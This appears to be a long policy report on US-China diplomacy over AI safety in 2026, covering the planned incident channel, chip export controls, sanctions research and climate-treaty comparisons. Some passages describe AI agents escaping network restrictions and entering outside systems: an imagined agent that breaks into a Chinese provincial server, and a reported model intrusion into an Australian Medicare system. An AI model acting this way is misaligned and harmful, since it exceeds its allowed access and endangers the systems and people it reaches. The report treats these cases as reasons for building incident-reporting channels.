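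Trump and Xi nevertheless met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention chip controls. Both governments were thus willing to talk about AI safety three days after the United States acted to slow China's AI industry.

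Bessent announced the talks' most specific result the next day on American television. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

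The reported understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is much less definite. If a commander approves an operation and an AI system later selects 40 targets, a human has been involved in the operation, but perhaps not in any of the 40 decisions. Bessent did not explain which kind of involvement the presidents meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the principle, but that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

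The clearest evidence of Chinese restraint came on 24 November, when Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China had imposed the ban in 2024 in response to new chip controls, then suspended it as part of the trade truce. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November, and Beijing could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting it lapse. That would have been a serious threat, because China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

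Analysts offered several reasons for the change. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was being patient because American agencies had different practices. Xi also has reason to want calm before the 2027 party congress. These motives have little to do with AI safety. They suggest that the truce, which China wanted to keep for other reasons, protected the AI talks.

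Other official contacts continued. The two militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times (2026) reports that the Shanghai meeting settled the topics for 2027. A new working group on agricultural trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Progress was slower on a memorandum about preventing military accidents. The delay was partly due to differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

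### The AI meeting planned for 27 November

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It described several rounds of online and in-person preparation on the agenda and participants. But EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month.

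By 4 December, neither government appears to have announced whether the meeting took place, was postponed or was cancelled, and no result is known. This silence is mild evidence that the meeting did not go ahead as planned, because China's Commerce Ministry disclosed the September discussion within days and announced the agricultural meeting the day after it ended. But officials could have met privately or moved the talks closer to the next summit. The November dispute is therefore not yet proof that the AI dialogue itself can withstand disputes.

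Meanwhile, the public argument sharpened. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using the rule on rented chips to suppress Chinese AI. It also said the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and investment firms over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. These sanctions may be separate from the penalties for distillation that American officials had considered in July. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman gave that warning on 4 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

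### The channels that China cut in 2022 and 2024

China has stopped official talks with the United States twice in recent years over Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, and on 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

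| Talks | Stopped | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | August 2022 | Leaders agreed to resume in November 2022; the envoys held full talks in Beijing in July 2023 |
| Defence policy | August 2022 | January 2024 |
| Maritime military safety | August 2022 | April 2024 |
| Regional military commanders | August 2022 | September 2024, by video |
| Nuclear arms control | July 2024 | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 |

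The military talks took much longer to resume than the climate talks, although they exist to prevent events such as a naval collision during a dispute over Taiwan. China suspended the arms-control talks after only one round, held in November 2023. Even so, the nuclear statement in Lima came four months after the suspension, and the declaration that China, Russia and the United States issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 also dealt with reducing nuclear risks.

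American chip controls did not have the same effect in this period. The United States introduced its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, and five weeks later Biden and Xi agreed to restart climate talks. The United States tightened the controls in October 2023, and within a month the two leaders agreed to restore military contacts and begin talks on AI. These cases resemble the dispute of November 2026, which the other channels also survived. The AI dialogue has not yet faced a crisis over Taiwan.

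Even disputes over Taiwan do not always interrupt talks. In December 2025 the United States announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies, but the two countries still held their maritime military talks in May and November 2026. Beijing wanted good relations with Trump in 2026 more than it had wanted them with Biden in the summer of 2022, and this may explain the difference better than the size of the provocation.

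### Why governments cut talks

Cancelling a meeting does a government little immediate harm. The government needs no new law, loses no exports and can reverse the decision whenever it likes, whereas a tariff or a ban on mineral exports would hurt some of its own companies. Cancelling still signals displeasure to the rival and to people at home who expect a response.

Any harm to safety from suspending talks comes later and may never occur. If serious AI incidents affecting both countries occurred at random about once every five years, the chance of at least one during a three-month suspension would be about 5 per cent, which a government might well accept. Over 20 months, the length of the suspension of the maritime talks, it would be about 28 per cent. Governments find it hard to know in advance how long a suspension will last, because resuming talks can look like giving in.

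Cutting talks that a rival barely values may not impress anyone, so a government does best to cut the talks that its rival values more than it does. The Biden administration had made both climate cooperation and military communication priorities, so China could punish it by withholding them. AI talks are more vulnerable to this if one side visibly wants them more. In his September meetings, Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz. If the American government keeps asking for a channel, it gives China something to withhold.

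Some Chinese strategists also doubt that crisis channels make China safer. They compare such channels to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver, because good communication lets American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast at less risk. The argument could apply to AI. If a quick warning reduces the damage from an escaped agent, a developer may feel freer to take chances in testing. This is a weak reason to have no channel, because a channel can limit harm even when the other side takes risks, but it helps explain why China has been willing to suspend its military channels.

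The United States also withholds diplomatic contact during disputes. In February 2023 it postponed a visit to Beijing by its Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed American territory. After an American fighter shot the balloon down, the US Defense Secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, even though the two defence ministries had had a working telephone line since 2008.

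### What might protect a channel

In theory, regular meetings and specialised staff make a channel harder to cut. People who meet every few months learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, and cancelling a scheduled meeting requires a deliberate decision. A dialogue with no set schedule can lapse because nobody arranges the next round, as happened after Geneva.

The US-China maritime military talks rest on an agreement that the two defence ministers signed in January 1998. UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026) explains that generals meet annually, working groups prepare the details, and meetings usually take place twice a year. The agreement did not prevent China from suspending the talks in 2022, but it probably made them easier to resume, because the officers still had it, along with a set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air and an established agenda. According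 to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, they have met twice a year since the talks resumed.

Routine exchanges between technical staff can be more durable. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other before test launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would continue these notifications. Staff send the messages in a standard form between centres that operate around the clock, so the exchanges can happen without ministers and without publicity. Stopping them would also endanger Russia, because a mistaken American reaction to a test could be catastrophic.

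An AI channel could copy parts of this, with the two governments exchanging a test message every week and their testing specialists meeting on dates fixed a year ahead. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, although he warned that distrust could slow it, according to EconoTimes. Such exchanges would give officials something to lose if the channel closed, even before any emergency.

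The personal commitment of Trump and Xi currently protects the AI dialogue, since Chinese officials would find it awkward to abandon something the two presidents agreed. But personal commitments change with leaders' moods and end when they leave office. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". The AI dialogue is not yet such an institution, as it has no published date for its next meeting.

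### AI talks under the trade negotiators

Placing AI under the trade talks has advantages. Both governments want the truce for economic reasons, so they have a strong interest in continuing to meet. He Lifeng and Bessent are senior enough to take a proposal directly to their presidents. The trade mechanism also kept working after the chip rule, whereas a separate committee of AI experts might have stopped if no senior official had defended it.

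However, the arrangement gives negotiators more opportunities to bargain. If talks on agricultural purchases are going badly, either side can delay the AI meeting and lose almost nothing, or offer to hold it in return for something else. China might reasonably ask why it should share its testing methods while the United States restricts its chips. American negotiators could be tempted to accept a weaker incident channel in exchange for better access to rare earths. Officials who specialised in AI would have fewer such trades to offer.

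The conflict of roles is especially clear on the American side. Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, but his department also administers American sanctions, including some that China's Commerce Ministry says the department has imposed on Chinese AI start-ups. Having both roles may help him keep one policy from wrecking the other. But for Chinese officials, the person proposing a safety exchange is also responsible for measures they regard as an attack on their AI industry. He Lifeng is in a similar position, as China's lead official in disputes over tariffs and minerals.

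The trade mechanism was working well in November, but its success did not obviously extend to AI. The agricultural group and the AI dialogue were both due to meet that month under the same two leads. The agricultural group met and reported publicly, but what happened to the AI dialogue is unknown. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, had told The Straits Times that agriculture was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start with something easy in order to build trust. His explanation doesn't assume bad faith, but it implies that trade negotiators will often leave AI until last.

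A clearer test will come when the truce expires in January. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports an American complaint that China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths. If the truce collapsed but the AI meetings continued, that would be good evidence that the two governments value the meetings separately from the truce. If the meetings stopped too, a tariff dispute would have harmed AI safety because the meetings were tied to trade talks. The governments could reduce this risk by leaving He and Bessent in charge but letting a technical group meet on its own schedule, whether or not the truce holds.

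### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is mainly an agreement to create one. Two months after the September summit, The Straits Times described it more cautiously, as an agreement in principle to "explore" a mechanism whose scope and operation were unclear. Berkowitz noted at the start that nobody had defined which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

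An imaginary case illustrates these gaps. During a training run in California, an AI agent gets past its network restrictions and enters a Chinese provincial government's server. The developer's engineers notice after six hours and stop the run. The channel can help only if the company tells the American government, but the September agreement is between two states and does not by itself oblige any company to do so.

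An American official must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The agent read some files but destroyed nothing. If only damage had to be reported, China would not be told and might discover the intrusion itself a week later. Reporting all unauthorised access, however, could produce so many alerts that officials on both sides stopped reading them carefully. The two governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance on examples of incidents to report, such as any uncontrolled access to a hospital, power grid or military network.

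A useful warning would tell Chinese engineers which server the agent entered, when it did so, whether it left any software behind and which flaw it used. American intelligence agencies might also exploit that flaw. The Chinese recipient has a harder problem, because a government caught spying could also blame a runaway agent. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical accident could therefore look like an attack, according to EconoTimes' summary of his article.

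Washington and Moscow settled questions like these in stages. The hotline they set up in 1963 was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not the "red telephone" to which journalists have likened the new US-China channel. The agreement specified the routes and equipment, and operators tested the link every hour. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Nuclear accidents were easier to define than AI incidents are, but the sequence suggests that the US-China channel could begin with working equipment and a short list of clear cases.

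A channel between two countries also leaves out all the others. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian system for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The US-China channel would have had no role even if it had been fully working, because the incident involved an American model and an Australian government system.

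## Can sanctions and export controls make an agreement more likely?

Some people support both cooperation on AI safety and tighter controls on China. The argument is that controls slow China's developers, and that the resulting lead gives American developers time to be careful. China might then accept safety commitments in return for relief from the controls, and honor those commitments for fear that the controls would return. Few people defend all four of these claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

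### The case for pressure

Many people in Washington believe that export controls slow China. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told US senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also credits the democracies' lead in compute partly to "bipartisan US export controls". Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company asked for tighter controls in July 2026, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors were weaker.

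Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks the risk would fall greatly if this allowed "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his view that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei therefore wants to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking tools, and to act against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

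Fewer people explicitly defend trading relief for commitments. Amodei described a related bargain in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would hold military superiority as a "stick" and offer the benefits of AI as a "carrot" until even its adversaries preferred to accept its terms. However, that bargain would require China to stop competing, which is much more than a safety agreement would require.

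*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international organisation certify countries that properly oversee their AI developers. Member states could refuse to export specialised chips to countries without a certificate. Countries would then have a reason both to join and to keep complying, because their access to chips would depend on meeting the standards. The current American controls don't give Chinese developers a way to gain access by meeting such standards.

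### How far do the controls slow China?

Nobody outside China knows exactly how much compute its developers have. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, puts China's current supply at 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In April 2026, two writers for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 2.8 million by separate methods in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but they were confident only to within an order of magnitude.

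Estimates of where China's compute comes from also vary. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their compute abroad in November 2026, and a third of their compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that IFP had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rentals and another 7 per cent from smuggling by the end of 2027.

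Smuggling is the most uncertain part. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it. IFP reached its 2026 figure of 276,000 chips by assuming that smugglers obtain 4 per cent of the chips that American companies planned to produce, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

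Under the IFP forecast, rentals would account for 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Even if the November rule stopped all of these rentals, China would still have about 6 million, well above its present supply, so the rule would slow the growth of China's compute but not reverse it.

In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops would put China's supply of frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rentals would mean a delay of five to six months. But the delay depends greatly on enforcement, which is doubtful. The exemption for recommender systems could cover much of what ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to rent in Malaysia, and Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, which reportedly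 bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, over suspected diversion.

A delay in compute does not cause an equal delay in capability. China's best models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a similar average of seven months from Epoch AI, but suggests adding two months because American companies often keep their best models unreleased for longer than Chinese companies do.

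The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth about three and a quarter months if all counted equally. If stopping rentals removed a third of China's compute, the advantage would rise to 24-fold and the lead would grow by only about two months. By this rough calculation, stopping distillation would extend the lead by about three times as much as stopping rentals.

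Reports of delayed models are consistent with this. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but fell behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into 2027 or later. The rule can hardly be the main reason Zhipu missed November, since it took effect on November 19 and gave existing rentals a grace period. Lin reports that Moonshot now puts out a major release roughly every six months, but that the gap could grow to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute, according to someone familiar with the company. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks measures against distillation work faster, because developers use other models' outputs late in training. Chip shortages would mainly affect the next generation of models.

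Chinese chips are improving but are not yet close to replacing American ones. IFP expects domestic production to total 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million the year after, according to SANA's *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*. That would supply about a third of the compute forecast for 2027. Huawei has brought forward a new training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Yet an analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* puts Huawei's total compute at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster.

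The Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang accepts part of the claim, saying in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) that the gap between the best US and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". The controls probably do slow China, but so far by months rather than years.

### Would a lead make the leader more careful?

A lead of seven to nine months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. If American companies slowed by a year while China kept its current pace, China would pull ahead. By his own reasoning, he needs either a longer lead or some agreement with China.

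China might not continue at the same speed, however. Its developers save time and money by following American ones, and without that help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, according to ChinaTalk. If following is worth six months to them, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer for new models to distil, so the American lead may hardly shrink. This makes it easier for the United States to be cautious, but it also makes an agreement less necessary. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, which supports controls, but not as a way to reach an agreement.

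A lead also does not make anyone careful by itself. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has used the American advantage as a reason not to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other if China dropped out of the race. Both companies' leaders endorsed pacing in autumn 2026 in response to AI agents that had broken into outside systems, not to news about Chinese chips, although their endorsement does suggest that a comfortable lead makes it easier to win support for pacing.

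A recent model of the AI race also casts doubt on whether export controls make an agreement more likely. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model, which comes from a preprint by KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In one version of the race, the leader would be willing to pause, but the laggard would use the pause to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not if it gets fewer chips. If that is right, giving Beijing evidence about accidents could do more to bring about an agreement than another chip rule.

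### What research on sanctions suggests

Political scientists have long studied whether economic pressure can extract concessions, mostly in disputes over wars, weapons and governments. The best-known survey is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far those imposing sanctions got what they wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases were successes, or about a third.

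Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, about 4 per cent of all the sanctions cases studied. He thought force had settled 18 of the others, and he found no evidence that the target had conceded in eight. Six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

The two counts differ so much mainly because they define success differently. Hufbauer and his co-authors counted cases where sanctions contributed to a good result, even alongside military action. Pape counted only cases where sanctions achieved the result without force and no other explanation was more credible. His standard is more relevant to frontier AI, since nobody is proposing to invade a country to secure a safety agreement. But it may be too strict for a bargain in which sanctions are one of several reasons to agree.

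Both counts also leave out most of the threats that succeeded without being carried out. Daniel Drezner made this point in 2003, and it means pressure succeeds more often than lists of imposed sanctions suggest. But China is already under chip controls, so it is past the stage at which a threat alone might have been enough.

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging. He found that governments are most willing to sanction their adversaries, but adversaries concede least. A country that expects more conflict worries that conceding will strengthen its rival and invite further demands, while an ally has less reason to worry about either.

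The earlier game can show why. Suppose sanctions reduce the target's payoff by 12 and the sender's by 4, while the concession the sender wants would reduce the target's payoff by 10 and raise the sender's by 10. A target that cares only about its own payoff should concede, because losing 10 is better than losing 12. If it also subtracts w times the sender's payoff from its own, conceding is worth −10 − 10w and holding out is worth −12 + 4w, so it should refuse whenever w is above 1/7.

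But a safety commitment also protects the country that makes it. If this protection reduced the target's loss from 10 to 4, the target would refuse only when w was above 4/7. Pressure is therefore most likely to work for commitments that China already partly wants, such as a working incident channel. It is much less likely to work for a limit on training, which China might see as accepting second place. The 2007 edition of Hufbauer's survey found a similar pattern, with sanctions succeeding about half the time for modest goals and less often for ambitious ones.

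Relief from American controls has some value to Beijing. The Business Times reports that the trade truce rests partly on an understanding that Washington will hold off on new technology restrictions while China supplies critical minerals. The Trump administration has also exchanged relief for money. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent tariff on each shipment. The United States has not yet obtained a safety commitment in exchange for relief, and a concession it has already exchanged for minerals is hard to use again.

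### The Iran nuclear deal

Sanctions helped to produce the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which an American president later abandoned. From 2012, American and European measures cut Iran's oil exports by about half. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms and admit international inspectors. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States also made a large concession by accepting that Iran could enrich uranium at all, so pressure alone did not produce the deal.

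Under the Iran nuclear deal, any of the other parties could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was cheating, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that resolution, neither Russia nor China could stop the sanctions from returning. This "snapback" is probably the best existing design for enforcing a commitment with the threat of renewed sanctions.

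Iran had no equivalent protection if the United States withdrew. The deal was not a treaty, and in March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. When Joe Biden's administration tried to restore the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give.

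Sanctions relief had disappointed Iran even before 2018. Many large European banks refused to do business there because they feared accidentally violating the American sanctions that remained. A government that lifts a restriction can't make private companies believe that the change will last.

China was a party to this deal and saw how it ended. Schelling wrote in 1966 that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only with the assurance "and if you stop I won't". If Beijing expects controls to return whatever it does, it has no reason to accept limits to avoid them. Beijing already sees the rule on rented chips as a broken understanding, while American officials say the rule only closes loopholes. Because the understanding was tacit, neither side can prove its reading.

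Unlike Iran, China can answer a broken promise by cutting off minerals that American industry needs, so leaving a deal with China would hurt the United States much more than leaving the Iran deal did. The two governments could also exchange relief and commitments in small steps, so that neither had to trust the other with much at once. A legal guarantee from Congress would help too, although Congress is moving in the opposite direction.

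### The case against pressure, and the replies

Critics argue that controls confirm what many in Beijing already suspect, that American talk of safety is a way to contain China. Amodei's September essay invited this reading by asking for restraint and chip controls together. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development". A Chinese official who wants a safety agreement then has to explain to colleagues why it isn't meant to contain China.

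Defenders of the controls can reply that the suspicion has not stopped the two governments from talking, even after the November rule, though the suspicion may well limit what the talks can achieve. Some supporters of controls also worry about tone. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but does not believe that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. A government could keep the controls and describe their purpose more narrowly, but Chinese officials would probably judge its intentions by the controls rather than the description.

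Another objection is that pressure speeds up China's effort to do without American technology. The day after the November rule was announced, shares in Chinese AI developers fell, while those of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China wants to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, and that the timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed".

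Defenders of export controls reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency in chips even without them. It had made chips a national priority long before the first broad controls of 2022. American officials now allow some sales of the H200, an AI chip, but Beijing has reportedly been willing to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Offering more chips would therefore not persuade China to stop making its own. But China cannot easily build the machines it needs to make them. Nick Brown argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are the hardest part of the process to replace. China imported about 90 advanced lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Brown thinks that at that rate it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

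These two objections lead to a third, that controls use up the leverage they create. A threat to withhold chips weakens each year if the target learns to manage without them. On the IFP forecast, this has not happened yet, because American designs would still provide about 65 per cent of China's AI compute in 2027. The leverage should therefore last for some years, but if it does decline, people who want to bargain with the controls would do better to start soon than to wait for a better moment.

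Pressure might also provoke a crisis instead of a concession. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. China's mild response to the November rule suggests that the danger is not immediate, but that rule threatened only months of delay. China might respond more strongly to a policy that threatened a permanent and growing gap.

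### Which controls could be traded?

A government can't bargain with controls it will never lift. Many defenders of controls want a lasting lead, and for them easing the controls would defeat the purpose. The controls therefore fall roughly into those Washington has shown some willingness to trade and those their supporters want to make permanent.

| Control | Could relief be traded? |
|---|---|
| Affiliates rule on companies owned by listed firms | Yes, since the United States has already suspended it as part of the truce |
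| Sales of the H200 and similar chips | Yes, since the administration already accepts a tariff in return |
| Chips rented outside China | Perhaps, because officials consider each licence individually |
| Individual places on the Entity List | Perhaps, if the organisation is not closely tied to the military |
| Chips more powerful than the H200 | Unlikely, and a bill in Congress would forbid it |
| Advanced chipmaking tools | No, according to most defenders, because China could use them to escape the other controls |
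| Protection against model theft and distillation | No, because companies would want it against any competitor |

Congress may soon make more controls harder for a president to lift. The MATCH Act would write the existing restrictions on chipmaking tools into law and press the Netherlands and Japan to match them. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, no president could then lift them alone. The AI Overwatch Act would give both chambers 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips, and would require officials to refuse licences for the most powerful chips. Amodei supports both bills, and a third on chip security, in a follow-up essay that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

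Under these bills, a president would need the consent of Congress to grant relief, and so would have less to offer Beijing. But the offers might be more believable, because relief that Congress had written into law would be much harder for the next president to revoke than the promise to Iran was. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, used trade penalties with some success, partly because its members had agreed in advance how a country could avoid them.

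Access to rented chips may be the most suitable concession for the US to offer, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within hours if the customer breaks its commitments, while chips shipped to China cannot be taken back. US officials have not said what they will consider when they decide on licences for rentals, so they could announce that a developer's safety testing will count in its favour. A company like Zhipu would then have something to gain from keeping the promises it made at Seoul. But Beijing would also have a reason to refuse, because Chinese developers would depend on chips that Washington could easily cut off during the next dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

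## How far does the comparison with climate agreements hold?

People who want an agreement on frontier AI often point to climate change, another problem that crosses borders and that no state can solve alone. Governments have negotiated over climate change since the early 1990s, and economists who study the resulting treaties can predict, under stated assumptions, how many countries will join one. Some of their results are encouraging for AI, because two states should find it easier to agree than two hundred. But the economists' models leave out military rivalry, and the climate treaties have a mixed record.

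### What climate agreements require

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change aims to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026) explain in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* that the treaty requires the United States to inventory its emissions every year but not to cut them. The treaty also created the yearly conferences at which governments negotiate further agreements.

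The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, but only for industrialised countries, which together promised to bring their average emissions in 2008–2012 about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. China and other developing countries had none. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* blames this refusal for largely wrecking the project. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus 30 per cent as a penalty, but it could avoid this by leaving. Canada, far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

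The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country choose its own target. Under President Joe Biden, for example, the United States promised to cut its emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. Each country must submit a new target every five years and report regularly on its progress, and outside experts review the reports. Countries are legally bound to follow these procedures, but not to meet their targets. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that global emissions have continued to rise every year.

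The safety pledges that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024 resemble the Paris Agreement in that each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk, much as each country sets its own emissions target. But the pledges lack the regular reports to an outside body that let countries in the Paris Agreement see who is falling behind.

### American and Chinese climate diplomacy, 2014 to 2023

The Kyoto Protocol had set an emissions target for the United States but not for China. In November 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising by about 2030. The joint announcement made it much easier to negotiate an agreement in Paris that covered all countries. In September 2016 the two presidents formally joined the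 Paris Agreement on the same day. The agreement took effect two months later, once countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of emissions had joined.

The two governments issued further joint statements in 2021. Climate talks stopped after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, but in November 2023 the two governments agreed the Sunnylands Statement, which supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. Dialogue Earth gives much of the credit to the two climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, who stayed in touch when relations were at their worst. They worked on the statement and then got some of its language into that year's UN climate agreement in Dubai.

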